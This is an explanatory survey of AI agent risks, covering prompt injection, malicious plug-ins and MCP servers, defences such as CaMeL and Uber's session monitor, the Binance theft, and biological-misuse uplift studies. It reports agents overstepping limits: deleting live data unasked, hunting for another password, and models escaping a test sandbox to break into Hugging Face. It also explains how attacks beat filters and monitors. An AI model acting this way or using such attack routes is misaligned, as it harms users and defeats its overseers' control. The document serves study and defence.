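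Agents respond to obstacles differently from older software. An ordinary backup script with the wrong password would have stopped and shown an error message, but the agent at PocketOS looked for another password. Agents are useful largely because they can find ways around problems, but this also means that engineers can't list in advance everything an agent might do, whereas they can test a fixed program on the cases it will meet. Yue's agent passed weeks of testing and then failed because the real inbox was bigger.

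Another difference Stein points to is that many agents run on the same few models. A fault in a widely used model could affect agents at thousands of companies at once. Stein acknowledges that such large-scale effects are still mostly theoretical. Companies also already use much of the same ordinary software, so this is a difference of degree.

### Tool AI and agent AI

If the danger comes from AI taking actions, developers could try to build AI that only advises. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Karnofsky called such an AI a "tool", meaning the whole system and not a function that a model calls. One example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent, by contrast, would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought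 that a very capable AI could work the same way as Google Maps, with a person inspecting each plan and its likely results.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such systems would lose out to agents for two reasons. First, a system that waits for a person is slower and costs more, so a trading firm that insists on approving each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or what to compute next will learn faster than one that has to use whatever it is given.

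The economic prediction has held up well. Language models began as something close to Karnofsky's tools, and companies connected them to other software within months of ChatGPT's release. Action tools now account for most of the tool use in Stein's census. Some programmers in Nolan's article also let their agents work without asking permission because it was faster.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether the choice was between one adviser and one agent. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Together, these services could do everything a general agent could, including developing better AI, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. One service could propose plans, another could criticise them, and a person could choose among them.

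Current products only partly fit this picture. A host that offers calendar and search tools looks like a set of services, and AutoDNA divides laboratory work among specialised agents. But a single model often chooses among all the services, and a browser tool lets it do things that nobody designed a service for. Drexler's limits depend on keeping the tasks narrow, but customers often prefer to delegate the whole job.

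### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. If asked whether a drug damages the liver, the system might give a probability of 30%, based on how well competing theories fit the evidence.

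The system would also treat what people write as data to explain. A language model trained to imitate text or please its users may repeat a popular falsehood, while Scientist AI should be able to represent that many people believe a claim without treating the claim as true. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the ability to act.

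One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the host would refuse the action if the estimate was too high. At PocketOS, it would have estimated how likely the deletion was to destroy live data. The guardrail might also have lacked information about which system the volume belonged to, but even a 10% chance of destroying live data should have been enough to stop a deletion that nobody had asked for.

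This is still a research proposal, and no one has shown that a system trained this way would match the abilities of the best agents. Even if it did, keeping understanding separate from action would be difficult, because a model that accurately predicts the results of actions is useful for choosing them, whatever its developers intended. A program could query the model for the command most likely to free up Friday, run that command, feed back the result and repeat, and the two together would be an agent.

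Gwern's point about learning is also a problem, because some knowledge comes only from intervening, as when Google's agent tracked down the apparently faulty pipette tip. But the agent didn't need to control the robot to do this. It could have proposed the test to a technician, who would have taken longer but could have refused.

Developers can therefore separate understanding from acting in a particular system, but only while its operator maintains the separation. Capable models may also get around the limits on their access. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during a security test and broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face.

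### Safeguards before autonomy in science

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar argument to laboratories. It classifies the risks of scientific agents by the user's intent, the scientific field and what the agent might affect, such as human health or the natural environment. Even a chemist with a harmless goal could get a plan that releases a toxic gas, because the model fails to predict the by-product or leaves it out of its answer.

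Tang and colleagues also look for weaknesses in each part of an agent. The model may produce false statements, the planner may fail to account for long-term risks, and the tools may carry out a dangerous step without oversight. They propose regulating the people who use agents, aligning the agents better, and taking account of feedback from the environment. They argue that making agents safer should take priority over making them more autonomous.

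The argument rests on reasoning and examples rather than a record of laboratory accidents, so we can't tell from it how large the risks are. Delay can also do harm. If an autonomous laboratory would find a useful drug a year sooner, each month that the laboratory's developers spend on safeguards makes patients wait longer for the drug. And developers can learn some safeguards only from experience. Google's researchers didn't know that liquid clinging to the inside of a pipette tip would spoil their measurements until it happened.

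That experience came from experiments with food colouring and water, where a mistake wasted a few plates. A laboratory can give a model wide freedom with harmless materials and let it read every instrument. Someone should test whether the laboratory's checks would stop a reaction that might release a toxic gas before the model is able to order one.

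## Hostile instructions, malicious plug-ins and leaked data

Nobody was trying to make Yue's agent delete mail, but a stranger can deliberately target an agent that reads a mailbox by sending a message written for the agent instead of its owner. If the model follows the message as if the user had written it, this is called a prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put text where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a comment in a shared document.

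### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Database programmers have largely solved a similar problem. Some early websites pasted visitors' input straight into SQL commands, so a visitor who typed SQL into the name box could delete a table. The remedy is to send the input separately from the command, so that the database runs only the command as SQL.

A language model has no separate channel of this kind. The host puts the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request and the text of an email into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's words more authority than the email's. The trained model usually does so, but unusual wording can defeat the training.

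Perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with the emails about Friday's meeting. One guest asks for a later start, and another asks for everyone's home address. Both requests arrived as data, and the user probably wants the assistant to act on the first but not the second. The model can't determine which requests the user would accept just from knowing who wrote them.

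### The confused deputy and three kinds of threat

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write usage statistics into a system folder. Users could also choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider induces to misuse its legitimate authority.

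An agent with access to a mailbox can become a confused deputy in the same way, because a stranger who can't open the mailbox can get the agent to do it. Requiring users to sign in doesn't prevent this, since the mail service receives a valid token from a host that the user has authorised.

The attacker may also be the plug-in's author. A prompt injection can arrive through a legitimate calendar plug-in, in an invitation from a stranger. A malicious plug-in may instead carry the hostile text in its own tool descriptions, which the host loads before the user asks for anything, or its ordinary code may steal data without involving the model.

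A plug-in that isn't malicious can also leak data. If a weather tool has input fields for the user's name and email address along with the city, even a model that resists every prompt injection will fill them in, because the request involves no deception.

### Three conditions for stealing data

In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. For example, if an assistant can search a user's mailbox, read web pages and send email, a hostile web page might get it to find a bank statement and email it to the page's owner. Removing any one of the conditions prevents this theft, but also makes the agent less useful.

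An assistant working from an empty account has no private data, so a hostile page can't make it leak the user's bank statement. It can still browse and write to hotels to compare prices, but it can't check whether the user is free on the travel dates or which hotel they liked last time.

A system that reads no untrusted content can total the user's own expense notes and send them to an accountant, but it can't read the accountant's reply. Untrusted content is hard to exclude completely, because most of the useful content in a mailbox comes from other people, and even the user's own notes may contain passages copied from a website.

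An assistant that can't send data out can still read the mailbox and the web and show its answer on the screen, but the user has to send every reply and make every booking. The host also has to block less obvious ways for data to leave. A web search sends its query to another company, and loading a picture from an outside site sends that site a request whose address can contain private text. In 2025, the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through a picture request, without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

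The three conditions cover theft but not damage. An assistant that can't send anything might still delete the bank statement if a web page contains an instruction to do so, so a tool that deletes files needs its own limits.

### A small chance, many times

Attackers can get past a defence that stops 99% of attacks by trying repeatedly. The chance of at least one success grows with each attempt, just as the chance of an error grows with each step in a long plan. With 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, it reaches about 63%. An attacker can spread these attempts across many people by sending the same email to 100 people's assistants.

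Real injection attempts, like real errors, aren't fully independent. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and in 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been 38% and 99%. Evidently, nearly all attempts failed against some of the test's targets, while a few attempts were enough against others.

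Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so these figures are for the state of the art a year ago. The success rate rises with repeated attempts, which is still a good reason to distrust any result based on only one attempt per target.

### What researchers found in the early stores

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, made an early attempt to list what could go wrong with ChatGPT's original plugins. They asked what the user, the plugin and the platform could each do to the others. They compared their list with 268 plugins in OpenAI's store in June 2023, reading the plugins' files and trying out the suspicious ones, and revised the list as they went.

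Researchers found numerous plugins that had the potential for the attacks on their list, but they did not claim that the developers meant any harm. A bug or a vague description could create the same danger. For example, ChatGPT chose plugins by their descriptions, so if it interpreted a description too broadly, it could send a user's request to the wrong company. It could also include details that the user hadn't typed, such as their country and state.

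OpenAI required plugins to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data, and said it would remove any plugin that changed after review. Iqbal and colleagues considered these rules too modest and the review process "frail".

Yan and colleagues later counted specific faults in 1,038 plugins. They found that 173 had broken access control, meaning their servers didn't properly check who was allowed to do what, and 368, possibly including some of the same plugins, risked leaking the developer's credentials. In 69, the information shown to users didn't match what ChatGPT received, and 271 linked to legal documents that couldn't be opened.

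Custom GPTs had similar problems with privacy. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) examined 119,274 GPTs from May 2024 and their 4,592 Actions, which connect GPTs to outside services. A fifth of the Actions collected ten or more items of data. Some collected passwords or access tokens, which OpenAI prohibited. Of the GPTs, presumably counting only those with Actions, 9.1% contained an Action that did this.

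Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected in their privacy policies, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. One policy stated that the company did not collect personal information, but its Action asked for the user's fitness level. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the Actions' written descriptions into types of data, which did not require running the Actions. The results therefore show what data the Actions requested, but not what their operators did with it.

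Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) did a much larger study, *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, of 786,036 apps from six stores. They found 15,146 with misleading descriptions and 1,366 that collected sensitive personal information against their own privacy policies. The 1,366 are about 0.2% of the total, but most of the apps were only sets of instructions, and the researchers obtained the data specifications of outside services for just 5,498. If all 1,366 come from that group, the rate is about 25%.

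The OpenAI products in these studies are now closed or closing, but one of their problems also affects MCP tools. The developer chooses which arguments the model fills in, so a user who never sees the call can't easily notice when an argument requests data the tool doesn't need.

### Malicious skills and servers

Newer cases involve authors who clearly meant harm. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the public store for OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign. These skills' instructions told users to first install another, supposedly required program, which stole passwords on Apple computers.

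About 12% of the store was therefore malicious. But almost anyone could publish there, so the rate is a poor guide to directories that check submissions. The method is more worrying than the rate because a skill is mostly text, so a virus scanner may find nothing wrong with it. The harmful program arrives only when the user or the agent follows the instructions.

An MCP server can also turn malicious after people have come to trust it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on `postmark-mcp`, an unofficial server for sending email. Its first 15 versions worked as promised, but the 16th added a line of code that secretly copied every email to the server's author. The attack did not use prompt injection, so even a perfectly secure model would have made the same tool calls.

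MCP servers that run on a user's own computer are especially dangerous. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes MCP's documentation, which says that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". Such a server can therefore read the user's files even if the model never calls it. The paper also cites a security vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

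### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools played a part. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises in detail the account that Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they put another engineer through fake job interviews and gave them an assignment containing malicious code.

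On 20 October, the attackers used this second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to break into the machines of two employees who worked on the wallets. One machine held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used credentials stolen from the other machine to launch a script, and five wallets sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. Unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), and Binance froze about $2.85 billion.

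Journalists and security experts disagree about how much AI had to do with the Binance hack. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes it to vibe coding, which means having a model write software from loose descriptions. The engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the malware was in Homebrew, which programmers use to install all kinds of software, and Binance caught that infection at the time.

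Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. According to the article's chronology, however, the tool only helped them reach the two wallet developers' systems. They then emptied the wallets with stolen credentials and a script.

Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) reports that Eric Schiffer warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" the day after the theft, before Binance had explained anything. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal argues that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The other steps were a tampered program, a fake recruiter, a malicious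 file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model".

Segal's reading fits the chronology best, but none of these accounts explains what the tool did on 20 October. The attackers may have planted text for it to read, or typed requests from the engineer's computer. If they typed requests, the attack wasn't a prompt injection, though the tool was still a confused deputy if it could reach machines that the engineer could not. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the tool had too much access.

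The theft might well have happened without it, because the attackers had already compromised two engineers by ordinary deception and could have tried the same on a third. The token that let them deploy software to the wallet system probably mattered more.

### What each defence can guarantee

Some defences make an attack less likely to work, while others limit what a successful attack can do.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
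|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Nothing, though fewer attacks succeed | An attacker keeps trying new wording |
| Filters that look for attacks | Nothing, though they catch many | An attack resembles normal work |
| Limited permissions | The agent can't exceed them | It misuses the permissions it has |
| Isolation | Data can't cross a particular boundary | The boundary has a gap, or false information crosses it |
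| Store review | At most, that one version passed a check | The author changes the plug-in later |

Published results often overstate how well training and filters work, because developers test them against a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

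*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber had used for over ten months. It uses the records that coding agents keep on employees' computers to reconstruct the user's request, the model's reasoning and the tool calls. A quick check picks out suspicious sessions, and a slower one examines them with access to the tools' source code and the company's policies. If an employee asked for a summary of a support ticket but the agent read login keys and contacted an outside website, the filter should flag the mismatch.

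The filter caught every attack on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, with three false alarms in 93 tasks. On a broader benchmark that Li and colleagues built from Uber's experience, it caught 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. They had accepted some missed attacks to keep false alarms rare. One rival filter they tested raised 40 false alarms on the same 260 tasks. At that rate, Uber's roughly 10,000 daily sessions would produce about 1,500 false alarms a day, and security staff would soon stop reading them.

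Even zero false alarms in 260 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 100 a day. The filter also collects its records once an hour, so it may report a theft only after it has happened. Uber uses a separate check to block leaks of credentials immediately.

Permissions and isolation protect the user even when the model has been fooled. Read-only access would have stopped an attacker from deleting Yue's mail, just as it would have prevented the accident. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code from job interview assignments in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer, so that the code can't reach the files on the real one.

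CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies isolation inside the agent. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts details such as a date or an address. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from, and can refuse to send a private file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

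With its guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent. It suits tasks that the first model can plan without reading the untrusted text, and it struggles with requests such as "do whatever this email asks". It also does not ensure that the extracted details are true. If a stranger's message gives the wrong time for a meeting, the program may put the wrong time in the calendar.

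Store review is the main defence against malicious authors, but the stores are very large. OpenAI's GPT Store alone had over three million GPTs. During the five months when Hou and colleagues collected data, 5,462 apps disappeared, but only 132 appeared to have been removed for policy violations. Hosts can also keep using the exact version that a reviewer approved, which would have stopped the change to `postmark-mcp` from spreading automatically. This doesn't work for a service on someone else's server, because its owner can change the code without the host knowing.

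### Whether better models could solve the problem

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate it the way they eliminated attacks on databases, and advised them to assume, when designing systems, that a model can be confused. Both views follow from the fact that instructions and data reach the model as one text.

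The comparison with scams also supports a more hopeful view. Companies can tolerate employees sometimes falling for a fake invoice because it happens rarely and because a junior clerk can't transfer the whole payroll. If models became harder to fool than a careful employee, most users might accept the remaining risk.

An attacker can rehearse on a public model in private until something works, then use it against everyone whose assistant runs on that model. Someone would notice if the attacker practised thousands of times on a particular clerk. So although better training is worth having, an agent with access to a bank account also needs a payment limit that no text can change.

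Companies can set such limits only for agents they know about. Canale and Soulis built a detector that looks for unapproved agents on company computers. When an agent ran only occasionally, the detector found it in about one scan out of three.

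## Misuse of scientific tools for biological and chemical harm

Defences against prompt injection protect users from outsiders, but they don't help when the user intends the harm, because the model is supposed to follow the user's instructions. In biology and chemistry, someone planning an attack may also ask for much the same thing as someone developing a medicine.

Knowledge or equipment is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A model that refused every question about venom could not have helped them with this research.

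Uplift is how much AI help improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with the other help available. If 6 in 100 people can complete a task with a search engine, and 9 in 100 can with a search engine and a model, the uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. A model that repeats a textbook page provides information but very little uplift if the person would have found the page anyway.

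### Four stages

A model connected to scientific tools might help someone cause harm at four stages, and each gives a different person or company a chance to stop them. A harmless project, such as making an enzyme that removes grease in cold water, goes through the same stages. The first is information, such as which natural enzymes digest fat. The second is design help, in which the model proposes a version that works at 15°C. The third is tool operation, in which an agent runs the software that predicts the new enzyme's shape. The last is physical execution, in which someone obtains the DNA, makes the enzyme and tests it on greasy fabric.

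Sandbrink (2023) distinguished language models, which mostly lower barriers for less skilled people, from biological design tools, which extend what skilled people can do. Design tools are trained on biological data such as protein sequences and have usually required some expertise to use. An agent that can operate a design tool weakens this distinction because it could give a less skilled person some of a specialist's capabilities.

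Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for the research institute RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* The agents could choose suitable tools and begin to use them, which might reduce the expertise a person needs. But starting a program is much easier than using it to produce a good design, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing agents' design abilities next.

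US research policy mostly applies to the last stage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the 2026 policy covers plans to create or modify certain dangerous biological agents, including plans that came from computer modelling. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless a party such as a country of concern is involved.

### The 2023 safety test

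Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes at Carnegie Mellon tested whether an early version of their Coscientist system would help with dangerous chemistry. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), they report asking it to make substances from official lists of controlled drugs and known chemical weapons. For four of the 11 prompts (36%), the system proposed a synthesis and looked for the documentation it needed to carry it out. It refused the other seven, two immediately and five only after a web search returned more information about the substance.

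The late refusals worried the researchers more than the overall rate did. A system that refuses because of what it happens to find in a search may not refuse next time. They also warned that the system mainly recognised substances already known to be dangerous, so it would be less likely to refuse a request involving an unfamiliar one.

The test measured how often the system would help. The researchers made none of the substances, so the test can't show whether the proposed syntheses would have worked. It also didn't measure uplift, because it had no comparison with what a person could find alone. Even a random sample of 11 prompts would be too small for a precise estimate, since four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The system ran on GPT-4 in the month after its release, so the 36% has little bearing on current models.

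### A trial with 153 novices

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

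The five tasks were proxies for dual-use work in virology. Access to the models made no significant difference to the main measure, which was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the result.

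This result depends on nine people, and one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The ratio of the two success rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

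Other measures from the trial were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

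The participants' behaviour suggests why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong answers to questions about specific materials, and novices can't easily spot such errors. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. By the end, the AI group thought the models were less helpful than they had in the second week, while the group without AI had become more convinced that models would have helped.

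Most of the models were from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Participants used them as advisers, without robots or specialised software. They also didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies, as an independent novice would. The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case for newer models or for models connected to laboratory tools.

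### What the companies concluded

In July 2025, about three weeks after the trial began and before its results were known, OpenAI took a precaution with its new agent, which could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat the agent as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, as Anthropic explained in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

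| Model (2026) | CB-1 | CB-2 | Anthropic's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | A "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | Reached | Not reached | Held "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Shares several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses |
| Mythos 5.2 | — | Not reached | Good at reviewing literature, poor at judging novelty |

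A model below CB-2 can still be dangerous. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, the general release of the model behind Mythos 5.

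The November assessment of Mythos 5.2 included an exercise with experts, with one scenario on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

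This exercise is newer than the trial, but it had no control group. The 15 days are the graders' guess, and the participants were judging their own work. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured whether novices could do physical work with 2025 models, whereas Anthropic's exercise measured whether experts could write good plans with a 2026 model, so a model could save an expert three weeks of reading and still be unable to teach a beginner to keep cells alive.

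The CB-1 judgements are harder to reconcile with the trial, because they do concern people with basic training. Newer models may be more helpful. A company also has reason to adopt safeguards before a trial shows a large effect, since waiting would mean releasing the model without them.

Critics have questioned how Anthropic makes these decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that the CB-2 judgement rests mostly on evaluations that need many human participants, and calls for third-party assessments. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to specify what score would have changed its answer, and doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Mowshowitz's second criticism seems right if each model is compared mainly with the one before it, because several small increases can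 add up to a large one.

### What a test score implies

Automated tests are cheaper than trials and easier to repeat, but many are too easy for current models. In another RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method from school testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many of the questions no longer gave useful information, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult questions they thought relevant to real risks.

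An average score can hide a large improvement on hard questions. If a test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, a model that goes from two correct hard answers to eight raises its total by only six points. Its abilities may have improved much more than that increase suggests.

Paskov, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) argue in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that what a test result implies about risk depends on how evaluators define, run and score the test, and that evaluators often don't document these choices. For example, if an evaluator gives an agent no credit when it refuses a task, a low score could mean either that the agent can't do the task or that it refused. If it refused, a user who found a way past the refusals might still get dangerous help from it.

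Other evaluation choices can instead overstate the risk. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts has shown that it can do the task, but a novice who can't recognise the successful attempt may gain nothing from it. Reporting only the best attempt would therefore make the agent seem more useful to a novice than it is, though it might fairly reflect the risk from an expert who could pick out that attempt.

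### Whether an experiment will run and whether it should

AutoDNA, the laboratory in Shanghai, first runs its instrument code in a simulation, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. In a commentary on AutoDNA quoted by Turner, the data scientist James Zou wrote, "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity."

Operational safety means that the experiment runs as intended without damaging the equipment or hurting anyone nearby. Biosecurity means preventing people from using biology to cause harm. A simulation can show whether each well has enough liquid and whether the robot arm will hit anything, but not what the product is for. A harmful protocol can pass all of these checks, and better checks would make it more likely to work.

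A student's harmless protocol might fail the simulation because it overfills a plate, even though no biosecurity reviewer would object to it. A laboratory needs both simulation and biosecurity review, because passing one is no evidence that a protocol would pass the other.

Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before anyone carries them out. Turner adds that laboratories should control access and record who authorised the work. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, agrees that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with steps that require human authorisation and a way to pause experiments. Turner also wants evaluators to test the whole system, including whether its screening catches prohibited experiments. Testing the model alone would not reveal whether the laboratory accepts whatever the model sends.

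### Where safeguards can stop someone

| Safeguard | Stage it covers | Information it uses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Information and design | The conversation | It is hard to infer who is asking and why |
| Access checks | Information, design and tools | The user's identity and employer | A qualified person can still have bad intentions |
| DNA-order screening | Between design and execution | The sequence and the customer | It works only at suppliers that do it |
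| Customer screening at cloud laboratories | Execution | The customer and the order | It doesn't cover people with their own laboratory |
| Review before execution | Execution | The full plan and its purpose | It takes expert time |

Refusals are the easiest of these safeguards to implement, but they are inconsistent. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models with 542 prompts in three tiers. The highest tier covers a narrow set of topics that it thinks companies should restrict, the middle one covers topics for verified researchers, and the lowest covers biology that everyone should be able to ask about. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' results were steady between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic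 model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. An evaluation done at launch can therefore become outdated even if the model's name doesn't change.

A company can enforce refusals and access checks only on a model it runs itself. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people can run copies on their own computers and retrain them. Preventing harm then depends more on later safeguards.

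Access checks let a company give different people different versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. But a check of qualifications alone might approve scientists who would misuse the model. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

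Another idea is to build barriers into the biological tools, so that people can use them but AI agents can't. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested such barriers for RAND and found them ineffective against today's agents, because a tool can't reliably distinguish a person from a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that capable agents may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from public material. The forum helped to fund Hong's trial and its members sell such agents, but this warning goes against their commercial interests.

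The later safeguards apply whichever model someone used, because a harmful design eventually requires physical material. In 2024, the biologists David Baker and George Church proposed that companies screen and log every DNA sequence they make. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024), investigators could decrypt the records if a new biological threat appeared. Even when screening misses a harmful sequence, the log could help deter misuse, because whoever made the sequence would know it might be traced to them.

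Cloud laboratories can also screen their customers. Boiko and colleagues considered a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than a machine that someone connects to the internet. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* adds that starting to use one is closer to establishing a client relationship than to opening an online account, and that the service is probably not worth the effort for small, unusual projects. So for now, an anonymous agent can't easily order an experiment. This protection comes partly from inconvenience, which companies may remove as they try to attract more customers.

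### Rare requests and false alarms

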